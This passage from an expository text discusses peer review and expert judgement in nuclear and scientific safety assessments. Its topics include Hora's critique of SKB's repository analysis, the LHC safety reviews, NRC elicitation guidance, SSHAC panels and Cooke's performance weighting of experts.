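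Hora's main finding was that SKB had no standards, procedures or working definitions for expert judgement. SKB's data report described the pessimistic value as the most unfavourable one within the range of uncertainty. The specialists who supplied the values did not seem to have used this definition, and Hora thought they had probably never received it. In many cases they apparently took the range of published results as their range of uncertainty. That range can only stay the same or widen as more results come in, so further research would make the experts appear less certain. The range is also too narrow when there are few studies. If three studies differ only through random error, each is equally likely to have the middle result, so the third has a two-in-three chance of falling outside the range of the first two.

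SKB turned its pairs of values into probabilities by giving 0.9 to the reasonable value (Hora's term for the realistic one) and 0.1 to the pessimistic one. Hora could find no statistical basis for this. To show the harm it could do, he took the figures for plutonium solubility at one site, where the pessimistic value was about 460 times the reasonable one. He assumed that the reasonable value was the middle of the lower 90 per cent of possibilities and the pessimistic value the middle of the top 10 per cent, which puts them at the 45th and 95th percentiles. He then drew a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) through the two points. On that curve, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the solubility is at least ten times the pessimistic value. If the dose rises in proportion to solubility, SKB's method would miss the same chance of a dose at least ten times its worst case.

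The same curve shows why the NEA team was right to question SKB's claim about the average. The curve's mean is about 13 times the mean of SKB's two-value distribution. Much of the difference comes from extreme solubilities that may be chemically impossible, so 13 is not a realistic correction. But it shows that giving a pessimistic value a probability of 0.1 does not guarantee a cautious average.

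Hora also found a problem that the regulators had not raised. SKB gave a probability of 0.9 to a defect rate of 1 canister in 4,000 and a probability of 0.1 to a rate of 1 in 1,000, which was the design limit. Hora doubted that a manufacturer would do four times better than the contract required. More importantly, SKB assumed that defects would occur independently. With 4,000 canisters and a rate of 1 in 1,000, one would then expect four defective canisters, and the chance of twenty or more would be practically zero. Now suppose that there is a 1 per cent chance of an undetected fault in the welding process, and that such a fault would affect a tenth of the canisters. The expected number is still four:

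0.01 × 0.1 × 4,000 = 4

But there is now a 1 in 100 chance of about 400 defective canisters. Hora argued only that SKB should have considered faults with a common cause. He did not claim that either calculation was realistic. The NEA team had asked for a fuller discussion of the likelihood and nature of canister defects, but had not raised the possibility of a common cause.

On most other points Hora agreed with the regulators, who had criticised SKB's treatment of expert judgement several times. But he thought they had done too little to help SKB improve it, beyond suggesting a formal process. SKB needed documented procedures for choosing experts. It also needed to tell the experts how it would use their answers and let them comment on the resulting distributions. He advised SSI to build up its own skills so that it could teach as well as criticise.

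Hora was asked directly whether SKB had described its methods for expert judgement well enough and whether the regulators had left out important issues, which probably helped him to find what others had missed. SKI's terms for the NEA team were much broader, and uncertainty in data and models was only one item. Reviewers with a broad remit are more likely to notice that two parts of an assessment do not fit together, but they have less time to examine any one assumption.

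These criticisms came early enough for SKB to use, about a decade before it applied in 2011 to build the repository at Forsmark. This time the Swedish government commissioned the NEA's review, which took over a year. According to SKB's *International review*, the team concluded that the safety analysis was a satisfactory and credible basis for the licensing process.

### Routine review by British operators

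WIPP and SR 97 were each reviewed by a panel assembled for the purpose. Operators of nuclear sites in the United Kingdom need peer review much more often, because they write safety cases for working facilities and revise them as the plant changes. They share an industry guide, *The UK Nuclear Industry Guide to Peer Review of Safety Cases*, updated in 2022. It is produced by the Peer Review Forum, where organisations from across the industry meet to compare their review processes and exchange experience. The guide sets out good practice agreed within the industry, whereas DOE had to follow NUREG-1297 as a condition of its application.

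A permanent review function can help prevent late reviews, because reviewers who are already in place can see a safety case in draft, before the operator has ordered equipment or built other analyses on it. But a reviewer who has advised on a draft has a stake in the result. Under NUREG-1297, someone who had advised on the work could not peer review it.

Permanent review also needs a steady supply of reviewers. The Peer Review Forum's terms of reference include making good use of contractors for niche skills, and its main current project is about how to find, train and keep enough suitably qualified and experienced people to do peer review.

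## Choosing reviewers who are both competent and independent

A shortage of qualified reviewers makes it harder to insist on independent ones. NUREG-1297, the NRC's guidance on peer review, calls for both qualities but makes technical qualification the primary consideration. Each reviewer needs verifiable credentials in the area they will cover and at least as much expertise as the original work required. An independent reviewer must not have taken part in the work, supervised it, advised on it or done its technical review, and should, as far as practical, be free enough from funding considerations to be impartial.

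Competence and independence often conflict because people become experts by working in a field, and a small field has few employers. Someone who knows how neptunium sorbs to granite in oxygen-free water probably learned it through work funded by a nuclear waste programme. A chemist from an unrelated industry would be more independent, but might not realise how easily stray oxygen spoils sorption experiments.

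NUREG-1297 also warns that a group can be biased in two ways even if each member is acceptable. It can be technically partial, where all the reviewers favour the same method, or organisationally partial, where they all come from the same institution. A panel of chemists from five universities would avoid organisational partiality but would still be technically partial if they all measured Kd on crushed rock. Organisational partiality can extend to a whole industry, as it did on the Japanese tsunami committee that included many power company employees.

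### The dispute over funding

Three of the comments on the guidance, which the NRC published along with its own position, concerned impartiality. Nevada, where DOE hoped to build its repository, feared that reviewers would come from contractors hoping for future work. Such a reviewer might be reluctant to offend a possible client even without having worked on the project. DOE wanted the NRC to delete the funding criterion. Maryland wanted the panel's prejudices balanced against each other, which assumes that most experts have some.

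The NRC kept the funding criterion but applied it only "to the extent practical". Excluding everyone who worked for DOE or its contractors might have been impossible, because DOE played a large part in American waste research and some subjects had few experts outside it. If a reviewer is not fully independent, the review report must explain why the applicant did not choose someone equally qualified but more independent. Under the guidance, the group should also be balanced, to reduce both kinds of partiality.

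This seems a reasonable compromise, since a strict ban could have produced independent panels that couldn't understand the work. But it only partly answers Nevada's concern, because the applicant writes the explanation itself and the hope of a future contract, unlike a past contract, usually leaves no record.

### Interests and leanings

Nevada was worried about a conflict of interest, which exists when a reviewer stands to gain or lose something from the outcome, such as a contract, a job or the chance to run an experiment. An intellectual leaning is a tendency to find some methods or conclusions more convincing than others because of one's training and past work. A reviewer can have either without the other. A retired professor with no financial ties, for example, can still have a strong leaning.

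Disclosure forms are much better at revealing conflicts of interest than shared assumptions, because conflicts are facts about a person's circumstances. Reviewers can list their employers, grants, shareholdings and previous work on the project, and somebody else can check the answers. They can also declare opinions they have published, but not beliefs they have never thought to question. When EPA audited the WIPP peer reviews, it found a problem with the conflict-of-interest paperwork, but no similar audit could have found an assumption that the panel shared with DOE.

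Eric Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) gives an example of bias from particle physics. Researchers were looking for free quarks, particles whose electric charge should be a fraction of an electron's, and their calculations matched the expected fractions very well. The match disappeared when researchers repeated the analysis with a random offset in the data, which hid the answer from them until they removed the offset at the end. A disclosure form would not have caught this bias.

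Conflicts and leanings also need different remedies. A panel can usually exclude someone with a serious conflict and find a replacement. Excluding everybody with a leaning would remove most of the people who know the subject, so it makes more sense to include people with different leanings, as Maryland suggested. But the organiser can only balance disagreements that people in the field already know about.

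### Who should choose

The developer is often best placed to find reviewers because it knows the field and pays for the work, but it also has the most to gain from a friendly panel. At WIPP, EPA could object to how DOE had picked a panel, but only after the panel had reported.

A regulator has less reason than the developer to want a favourable answer, and can choose reviewers to examine a particular weakness, as the Swedish radiation authority did when it asked Stephen Hora about expert judgement. But when regulators produce their own scientific work, they are in the developer's position. The NRC's *Applying OMB Peer Review Guidelines* explains how the agency follows White House rules on reviewing influential scientific information. The agency's executive director for operations approves the decision that a document is influential enough to need peer review under these rules.

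Regulators and governments can also let an international body choose the reviewers. By 2011 the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) had organised more than 15 reviews of national safety cases for waste disposal (NEA, 2011). Foreign reviewers are less likely to depend on the developer for work, but they may still think alike. The NEA (2020) attributes the success of international peer review within the OECD partly to a homogeneous membership and a high degree of trust between countries. An earlier NEA document (2005) gives reviewers a checklist so that they bring the "safety-case culture" of the NEA and the International Atomic Energy Agency to their work. Reviewers can use the checklist to show a country how its safety case compares with international practice, but if that practice has a gap, the checklist can have the same gap, as can the borrowed lists used in scenario development.

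Learned societies can draw on a wider range of people. One list of nine reviewers from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, consists of four people from universities, a retired NRC official, a member of an environmental group, a consultant, and officials from state agencies in Nevada and California. They probably had different views about nuclear regulation. The academies keep the draft and review comments confidential, which may encourage reviewers to be frank but also prevents readers from learning what they objected to. By contrast, a panel under NUREG-1297 can publish a member's dissent.

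Another way to keep the developer from choosing its own critics is to have a separate committee find and vet the reviewers. The developer only supplies the work. Congress did something similar on a larger scale in 1987, when it set up a permanent board to evaluate the technical and scientific validity of DOE's waste programme (Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, 2022). The National Academy of Sciences nominates the board's members and the president appoints them. The law bars anyone who works for DOE, its national laboratories or its waste contractors from serving.

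Such arrangements deal well with conflicts of interest. They do less about reviewers' leanings, because selection committee members usually belong to the field and tend to think of colleagues whose work they respect. The committee can also choose only from existing experts, which is a serious limitation when almost all of them want the project to go ahead.

### The reviews of the Large Hadron Collider

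CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, faced this difficulty with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring in which beams of protons collide at very high energy. Critics feared that the collisions might create a microscopic black hole that would grow and consume the Earth, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Few people outside particle physics could assess these scenarios, and according to CERN, half the world's particle physicists came there for their research.

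Years of safe operation would not settle the question about black holes either. In one scenario physicists analysed, a black hole would take at least 300,000 years to threaten the Earth. The safety case therefore had to rest on argument, as it does for a waste repository.

The main argument is that cosmic rays have already caused collisions like the LHC's, and the Earth has survived them. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) estimated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have hit the Earth since it formed. About 10¹⁷ collisions would occur in each of the two main detectors over its lifetime, so the Earth has already been through the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes.

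This argument has a gap. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and, if it had no electric charge, might pass straight through the planet. Protons at the LHC collide head-on, so a black hole made there could be slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Michelangelo Mangano of CERN therefore looked for objects dense enough to stop the fast ones. They identified eight white dwarfs, the compact remains of stars, that should have trapped any such black holes but have survived.

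The table shows who carried out the main safety reviews, beginning with one for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State.

| Review | Who arranged it | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| RHIC, 1999 | Brookhaven's director | Four physicists |
| LHC, 2003 | CERN's director-general | A panel with one member from CERN |
| LHC, 2008 | CERN's management | Five physicists, at least four from CERN |
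| Opinion on the 2008 report | President of CERN's Council | Five members of CERN's Scientific Policy Committee |
| Giddings and Mangano's paper, 2008 | The journal *Physical Review D* | Anonymous referees |

Johnson found that every major paper behind these assurances had an author with a compromising affiliation. He describes three of the four RHIC authors as experimental physicists who planned to work on the machine, but two of them, Robert Jaffe and Frank Wilczek, were theorists. He also counts all of the 2008 LHC report's five authors as CERN physicists, but a revised version of the report places one of them, Igor Tkachev, only at the Russian Academy of Sciences.

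Giddings is a more telling case. He had no official post at CERN while working on the paper in 2007 and 2008, and the paper gave only his Californian affiliation. But in 2006 CERN had approved his application for a visiting position, which he held in 2009. Nevada had feared something similar from contractors. A disclosure form would have revealed the position only if it covered future posts as well as current employers.

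Mangano co-wrote the paper and belonged to the group that relied on it for the 2008 report, which would disqualify him as a peer reviewer under NUREG-1297. But CERN never presented the group as independent. It makes more sense to compare its members with SKB's staff, who wrote the safety assessment for their own repository, and to ask who checked the group's work.

To review the report, CERN relied mainly on its Scientific Policy Committee, which it described as 20 independent external scientists. The president of the Council, CERN's governing body, asked the committee for an independent opinion, so the management that had commissioned the report did not choose its reviewers. The five members who examined the documents included Gerard 't Hooft, a Nobel laureate in physics. They fully endorsed the report in a four-page opinion, *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, but noted that the white-dwarf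 argument would need more work before it could be applied to much more powerful colliders.

These reviewers were competent, and they were not CERN staff. But the committee also advises the Council on CERN's scientific programme, most of which was by then the LHC, and its members belonged to the community that wanted the laboratory's results.

### Johnson's argument about courts

Johnson, a law professor, asked what a judge should do if somebody sued to stop such an experiment. Several people had tried to stop the LHC, but no court had ruled on the merits. The Swiss case failed because CERN has legal immunity there, and a court in Hawaii found it lacked jurisdiction. A judge who did hear a case would be unlikely to resolve the physics. Johnson had spent much longer on it than a judge could before a preliminary hearing, and still did not feel able to say which side was right on a disputed point.

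Judges normally turn to expert witnesses. In the United States, under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, they can exclude scientific testimony as unreliable after considering whether the expert's theory is testable, has been peer reviewed and published, and is generally accepted by other scientists. Testability doesn't help here because the plaintiffs are trying to prevent the test. Peer review favours CERN, but Johnson gives it little weight because the critics had put their papers online, where other physicists scrutinised them.

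General acceptance also favours CERN, but Johnson argues that it should count for almost nothing. The plaintiffs claim that particle physicists have misjudged the risk of their own experiment, so a judge who defers to the consensus of particle physicists lets the people accused of the mistake decide whether they made it. The consensus will also favour the experiment in any such case that reaches a court, because if most physicists had thought the collider was dangerous, CERN would not have built it and nobody would need to sue.

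Even honest physicists who have doubts have good reasons to keep quiet. If they speak out and are wrong, they look foolish, and if they succeed in stopping the machine, they can never prove that they were right. Physicists may also tolerate a larger risk than other people would, since they value the results more. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever", but how small a risk must be before it is insignificant is partly a question of values, on which expertise in physics gives no special authority.

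Johnson proposes that courts examine the people and the process as well as the physics. A judge could ask how settled the underlying theory is, how many steps in the argument depend on discretion, whether the group discourages dissent, and whether there are conflicts of interest. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) adds that a simple argument deserves more trust than a complicated one because it leaves less room for bias.

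In the same chapter, Johnson suggests comparing what scientists say about their own experiments with what they say about other people's risks. Johnson's example is Lisa Randall, a particle physicist who considered the risk from black holes at the LHC negligible. Writing about the financial crisis, Randall warned that experts can be shortsighted and have conflicts of interest, and that unlikely events deserve attention if they could do enough harm. Randall acknowledged the tension and admitted not quite knowing how to resolve it. The comparison is suggestive, but it can't show that Randall was wrong about black holes, because someone can consistently distrust bankers' models and trust an argument from cosmic rays if the evidence for the argument is better.

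### The physicists' replies

In Cartlidge's *Law and the end of the world* (2010), James Gillies, CERN's head of communications, pointed out that the policy committee consisted of scientists from outside CERN and that the 2008 report had been peer reviewed. CERN's *The safety of the LHC* lists other supporters, including three professional societies and well-known figures from other fields, such as the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the astronomer Martin Rees. Penrose and Rees had less to gain from the LHC than the people who would use it, but a statement of confidence is not a documented review. Rees had earlier put the risk at no more than one in 50 million. Johnson reports that, according to Ellis, Rees later said he had never made an estimate and did not believe there was any risk.

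Don Lincoln, a Fermilab physicist who worked on one of the LHC's experiments, objected that an adversarial trial can give too much weight to arguments the science does not support. He thought a judge or jury would have to understand the physics fully. John Ellis, a CERN theorist who co-wrote the 2008 report, agreed that a court could not avoid asking whether the science was right. Ellis compared Johnson's article to a prosecutor's speech. He also said there was no scientific motivation for the safety reviews and called them "a foregone conclusion", because every new worry came back to the argument from cosmic rays.

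Johnson later quoted this remark as apparent confirmation that the research had lacked detachment. Ellis may only have thought the evidence was overwhelming. But the argument from cosmic rays did have a gap, and a reviewer who is sure of the answer is less likely to find other gaps.

The history of the argument supports Lincoln and Ellis on competence. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams of theorists, one of which included Giddings, showed that the LHC might make one if space has extra dimensions. The 2003 panel replied that any black holes would evaporate, and in 2004 a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned whether they would. Giddings and Mangano then acknowledged that the Earth's survival was not enough on its own. Johnson fairly sees this as a series of confident assurances that CERN quietly replaced.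 But physicists found and published each of these weaknesses, which would be surprising if they were suppressing their doubts.

Reviewers can meet the strictest test of independence and still be of little use if they lack competence in the field. Otto Rössler, a chaos theorist with no stake in the LHC, calculated that a black hole produced there might destroy the Earth in little more than five years. Two specialists in gravitation, Hermann Nicolai and Domenico Giulini, replied that he had misunderstood general relativity.

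I find Johnson more convincing about procedure than about the courts. A judge who cannot follow the physics can tell that the assessors had a stake in the answer, but not whether that affected their conclusion. Everyone involved could have had a conflict of interest and still been right about the white dwarfs. But CERN could have made its reviews more independent without giving up much expertise, for example by having an outside body choose specialists in white dwarfs or general relativity who had no plans to work on the LHC.

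Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, wanted experts with no stake in such experiments to assess them before construction, against a risk limit agreed in advance. By the time of the 2008 report, CERN had almost finished a machine that cost €6.3 billion. Francesco Calogero, another physicist, proposed that a blue team assess the danger as objectively as possible while a red team tried to prove that the experiment was dangerous. Even physicists who hoped to use the collider could serve on the red team, because they would earn credit for finding a flaw, though they would probably overlook anything that the whole field took for granted.

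## Expert elicitation and panels that follow the work

Even well-chosen reviewers can do little with a judgement that was never recorded, and formal elicitation creates that record. *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation* (Kotra, Lee and colleagues, 1996), usually called NUREG-1563, sets out how the NRC wanted DOE to conduct elicitation for Yucca Mountain.

The NRC staff did not want elicitation to replace measurement. In 1989 they complained that DOE's plans for the site relied on it too heavily as a substitute for data, and they later criticised how DOE had run two elicitations and used the results. Kotra and colleagues therefore recommend considering elicitation when data are not reasonably obtainable, when a large uncertainty matters to compliance, when more than one conceptual model fits the data, or when somebody must judge whether a bounding assumption is cautious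 enough.

### From a question to a distribution

Suppose DOE needs a Kd for neptunium in groundwater without oxygen. It first states what the value is for, since a best estimate and a cautious limit would be different numbers. It then recruits a "normative expert", trained in statistics and in helping people express their beliefs as probabilities, and a generalist who knows how the performance assessment will use the result. These two give no estimates themselves but together choose the subject specialists who do. The specialists should hold a range of views, disclose their conflicts of interest and agree to let DOE publish their names with their judgements.

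The group next breaks the question into simpler ones. "What is the Kd?", for example, includes the questions of how much oxygen got into the published experiments and how far crushing inflated the results. This step is probably the most likely to expose a hidden assumption, because the specialists have to agree on the wording of each part. Everyone then receives the same background material, which should cover the full range of views. The specialists also practise stating probabilities and learn about common biases, such as overconfidence.

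The normative expert and the generalist interview each specialist in private, so a senior colleague cannot sway the answers. They ask everyone the same questions and record the reasoning. Afterwards they show each specialist what their answers imply. Someone who gave a narrow range for Kd may notice that it excludes a measurement they trust, and can revise the range as long as the record explains why.

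DOE may then combine the answers, but it must keep the individual ones. Suppose three specialists put the chance that Kd is below some critical value at 1 per cent, 1 per cent and 40 per cent. The average is 14 per cent, which none of them believes. A reviewer who sees only the average would not know to ask what the third specialist knows or has misunderstood. When views differ widely, Kotra and colleagues want the specialists to comment on each other's reasons. If the gap remains, DOE should carry each view into the performance assessment or use the views as the extremes in a sensitivity analysis. The final record should separate what the specialists said from any later smoothing or averaging, and DOE should revisit the elicitation if new data could change the specialists' minds.

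The section on expert judgement in the EPA rule for WIPP sets out who may take part in an elicitation. There must normally be at least five experts, and at least two-thirds of them must work for neither DOE nor its contractors. If DOE can show that too few independent experts are available, the minimum falls to one-third. The people who request or will use the judgement cannot serve, and members of the public must have a chance to present technical views to the panel. DOE's 1996 application contained no formal elicitation, but in 1997 EPA required one for the size of the waste particles that a future borehole might disturb.

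All this makes a judgement much easier to check, but private interviews cannot reveal a mistake that all the specialists share.

### The SSHAC process

Earthquake specialists developed a different approach after two large studies in the 1980s, both relying on expert judgement, produced significantly different estimates of the hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States. The NRC, DOE and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend how to run such studies. The committee reported in 1997, and the NRC added practical advice in 2012 in *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies*. The NRC consolidated it in 2018 in *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, or NUREG-2213.

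A seismic hazard study estimates how often shaking at a site will exceed each level of strength. This requires one model of where and how often earthquakes start, and another of how strongly the ground will shake during them. In the evaluation stage, a team collects existing data, models and methods and tests how good they are. In the integration stage, it builds its own models, which should represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is its upper and lower limits.

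The team usually expresses these interpretations as a logic tree, in which each fork is an open question and each branch is a possible answer with a weight. Suppose specialists disagree about whether the largest earthquake a nearby fault can produce is magnitude 7.0 or 7.5, and about which of two ground-motion models to use. The table gives made-up figures for how often the shaking would exceed a damaging level.

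| Largest earthquake | Ground-motion model | Combined weight | Times per 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 (weight 0.7) | X (weight 0.6) | 0.42 | 1 |
| 7.0 (weight 0.7) | Y (weight 0.4) | 0.28 | 2 |
| 7.5 (weight 0.3) | X (weight 0.6) | 0.18 | 4 |
| 7.5 (weight 0.3) | Y (weight 0.4) | 0.12 | 8 |

The mean is the sum of each frequency times its weight:

0.42 × 1 + 0.28 × 2 + 0.18 × 4 + 0.12 × 8 ≈ 2.7 times per 100,000 years

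If the team had never heard the case for magnitude 7.5, the mean would have been 1.4, about half as much. This is why the team works so hard in the evaluation stage to find every serious view. But it must leave out any model it considers indefensible, rather than give it a token weight to look inclusive. The tree then reflects the team's actual judgement, but it excludes a correct idea if the whole field has dismissed it.

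There are four levels of study, which differ mainly in how many people take part and how much they interact. All four require defined roles, evaluation, integration, full documentation and a participatory peer review panel, which follows the study from its plan to its final report.

| Level | Who builds the models | Contact with outside experts | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A team of about two | Little or none | About two members |
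| 2 | A small team | Individual conversations or e-mails | Two or more |
| 3 | Teams of five or more | Workshops | Four to seven |
| 4 | Five to ten experts on each subject, or four to six small teams, each with its own model | Workshops | Four to seven |

Level 4 is closest to a classical elicitation. A facilitator meets each expert separately and then combines their logic trees, often with equal weights. The combined tree can be enormous. PEGASOS, a Level 4 study for Swiss nuclear plants, ended with 10²⁶ combinations of branches. At Level 3, a single team debates until it agrees on one tree that every member must be willing to defend. The NRC considers the two levels equally reassuring, and Level 3 has become more popular. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the NRC asked the owners of American nuclear plants to reassess their earthquake hazard, and by 2018 every plant had a Level 3 study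 to draw on.

### What the panel does at each stage

A Level 3 panel starts by reviewing the project plan, including the choice of team members. It then attends three workshops, each usually lasting three to five days.

The first workshop identifies the issues that most affect the hazard and the data relevant to them. "Resource experts" present their data and its limitations without arguing for an interpretation. Analysts may show early calculations, but they should divide the results by a reference value so that nobody learns whether the results suggest the site is dangerous or safe. The hidden offset in the search for free quarks served the same purpose.

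Before the second workshop, the panel checks the agenda and the list of speakers, and can suggest others. At the workshop, "proponent experts" argue for rival models and the team challenges them. In the example above, a panel member could ask at this stage why nobody had invited the main advocate of magnitude 7.5. Raising the objection then would take little effort and could almost double the calculated hazard.

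Panel members attend these two workshops only as observers. They raise concerns in a daily debriefing and send written comments afterwards, and the team's leaders reply in writing. Between workshops, one or two panel members watch the team's working meetings and report back to the rest of the panel.

The team presents its preliminary models at the third workshop, where the panel members, until then observers, question the team directly. They meet the team again when the models are final but the report is not yet written. They then review the draft report and, once satisfied with the finished version, send the sponsor a closure letter. In it they state whether the study followed the SSHAC process and whether the team justified and documented its technical assessments.

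The guidelines acknowledge that no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the centre, body and range, so confidence has to come from the process and the panel's letter of endorsement. The panel also does some of the quality assurance. The NRC requires formal QA for the final hazard calculations, but not for every dataset the team considers, because a strict rule could exclude useful measurements from universities or the US Geological Survey. It relies on the team and the panel to notice if such data are poor.

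Panel members may ask whether the team has justified its weights, but they are not supposed to judge the weights in detail. In the example, lowering the weight on magnitude 7.5 from 0.3 to 0.1 would reduce the mean from 2.7 to 1.8, yet a panel could accept the reasons given for either weight.

### Early influence and lost distance

The main argument for a participatory panel is that a team can act on early objections more easily than on late ones, such as the objection to WIPP's Spallings model. The NRC warns that a problem found in a late review may force a team to repeat almost the whole study. A panel that has watched the work also knows which alternatives the team considered and why it rejected them, and much of this information never reaches a final report.

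How often panels change a model is harder to establish. The guidelines list ten Level 3 studies that were complete or under way, including ones for Hanford in Washington State and a proposed plant at Thyspunt in South Africa, but the list gives each study's purpose and not its panel's objections. The guidelines' advice draws on interviews with 27 practitioners, two of whom, Julian Bommer and Cliff Munson, were also among the six authors. Their experience is valuable, but people who have spent years running SSHAC studies are likely to think well of the process. A better test would be to count, from the written comments and replies in completed studies, how many objections changed a branch or a weight and how many changed only a paragraph.

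Reviewers who are involved early may become attached to what they have helped to shape. The guidelines recognise a similar danger for the team, and advise against writing up preliminary models in detail because experts who have put effort into documenting an early view become reluctant to abandon it. Panel members who have commented on each version could be reluctant too, because objecting to the basic approach at the end would mean admitting that they had missed the problem at three workshops.

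NUREG-2213 has several safeguards against this. Panel members must not take part in the technical assessments, and their comments go through the project manager. They judge whether the team has justified its models, not whether they agree with the models themselves. They serve as individuals and do not represent their employers. The panel's chair has to remind them that they too are subject to cognitive bias. The guidelines acknowledge that, in such a small field, members will probably know the people they are reviewing and may be working with them on something else, so the project should disclose such ties at the start.

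These rules formally separate the roles, but the sponsor appoints the project manager, who picks the panel's chair and then chooses the other members with the chair. The chair also has to bring the panel to a consensus, and the panel regularly advises the team on how to improve its work. An ordinary peer review under NUREG-1297, by contrast, allows dissent and excludes anyone who advised on the work. A closure letter is therefore good evidence that a team considered the alternatives known to its field, but weaker evidence that an outsider would accept the result.

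The regulator also checks the study. Its staff can observe the workshops, and after the closure letter they can accept the study, accept it with exceptions or reject it. The guidelines suggest that they ask, among other things, whether any unresolved panel comment could significantly affect the results. The guidelines also say that a properly conducted study is highly unlikely to be rejected, so delay is a greater risk to the sponsor than rejection.

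### Whether newer guidance has replaced it

NUREG-2213 appears to be current. In June 2026 the NRC's website still carried the October 2018 edition by Ake, Munson and colleagues. The NRC memo *Process for the Ongoing Assessment of Natural Hazards Information Periodic Report* (Martinez Navedo, 2025) cites it as the source of the SSHAC guidelines and mentions that research with the US Geological Survey will feed into future updates.

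The NRC's broader guidance on elicitation, NUREG-2255 (2022), builds on NUREG-1563 and NUREG-2213. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) summarises the guidance and describes a trial. NUREG-2255 has ten steps, and the last is a participatory review that runs alongside the other nine. Its aim differs slightly from that of NUREG-2213, because experts are meant to represent the centre, body and range of the technical community's views. If the whole community is wrong, an elicitation that meets this aim will reproduce the error. Under NUREG-2213, the team at least judges which interpretations are defensible, though its members come from the same community.

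In the trial, six specialists held a two-and-a-half-hour workshop on how to estimate whether the operators of a nuclear plant would have enough time to respond to an event. Two more took part by e-mail. Coles and colleagues found the structure useful even on this scale, but they did not have the resources for a participatory review. Small elicitations probably often go without one, even though a small group is more likely to share a blind spot.

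Even a good panel's endorsement covers only what people knew at the time. A Level 3 study published in 2012 produced the model of earthquake sources for the central and eastern United States. Users have since checked new information site by site, but Arcos (2026) argued in *Should the CEUS SSC Model Be Updated?* that the whole model was due for an update.

### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

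SSHAC studies and NUREG-1563 both rely on training to reduce overconfidence. The NRC says the most effective remedy is to make experts aware of their biases. That seems optimistic, since psychologists have often found that people remain overconfident after a warning. Neither procedure measures whether the training worked.

The mathematician Roger Cooke, who developed his method at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, proposed to measure it. His "classical model", set out in the 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, mixes the real questions with calibration questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the calibration questions, or will soon, but the experts do not. For each one, an expert gives a low, middle and high value, judging that the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance respectively of falling below them.

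These values divide the range of possible answers into four intervals. If an expert's probabilities are right, over 20 questions the true answer should fall below the low value about once, in each of the two middle intervals about nine times, and above the high value about once. The table compares these counts with the results of two imaginary experts.

| Where the true answer fell | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
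|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low value | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Between the low and middle values | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Between the middle and high values | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Above the high value | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Expert B's ranges should have contained the truth 18 times out of 20 but did so only 12 times, so they were much too narrow. Cooke measures the mismatch by comparing the observed proportions *s* with the expected ones *p*:

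*I* = sum of *s* × ln(*s*/*p*) over the four intervals

With *N* questions, he then calculates 2*NI*. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least that badly by chance, which he looks up using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. For A, *I* is about 0.0056, so 2*NI* is 0.22 and the score is 0.97. For B, *I* is about 0.31, so 2*NI* is 12.4 and the score is 0.006.

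An expert could get a good calibration score by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Cooke therefore multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Suppose A's information score is 1 and B's is 2. The products are 0.97 and 0.012, so B gets about 1 per cent of the combined weight, compared with half under equal weighting. Analysts often also set a minimum calibration score and give no weight to anyone below it.

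Calibration questions may not resemble the question that matters. An expert on sorption could be tested on laboratory results that other chemists have not yet published, but those experiments last months and the repository has to last 10,000 years. An expert who predicts such results well may be no better than anyone else at predicting what happens after the next ice age.

Cooke's defenders reply that the questions test both what experts know and how well they know the limits of their knowledge. If B's ranges miss the truth on 8 of 20 questions with known answers, it would be odd to trust them more when the answer cannot be checked. Weighting the experts equally does not avoid the problem, since it means assuming, without any test, that B deserves as much influence as A.

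Some studies have tested whether performance carries over from one question to another. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen objected that supporters of performance weighting had been testing the weights on the same questions used to set them. When he set the weights with some questions and tested them on others, he could not show a clear advantage over equal weighting. Abigail Colson and Cooke later ran a larger test of this kind on 33 studies, and performance weighting did better in most of them. This is a reasonable argument for using performance weighting, but all the test questions had known answers, so the results cannot show that the advantage extends to questions without them.

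The choice of questions can also hide a shared bias. If the answers come from experiments on crushed rock, chemists who forget to correct for crushing will predict them well, and their judgements will receive more weight. Results from intact drill core would expose the mistake, but only if the question writer includes some.

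## Independent re-analysis by regulators, rival teams and critics

Cooke's calibration questions test the experts. A regulator can also test the analysis by having a second team redo it. A reader can easily miss an unrecorded choice, but a team that starts again from the data has to make every choice itself to get a result. If the two results differ, the teams can trace the difference to its source, which may be a judgement that nobody had recorded.

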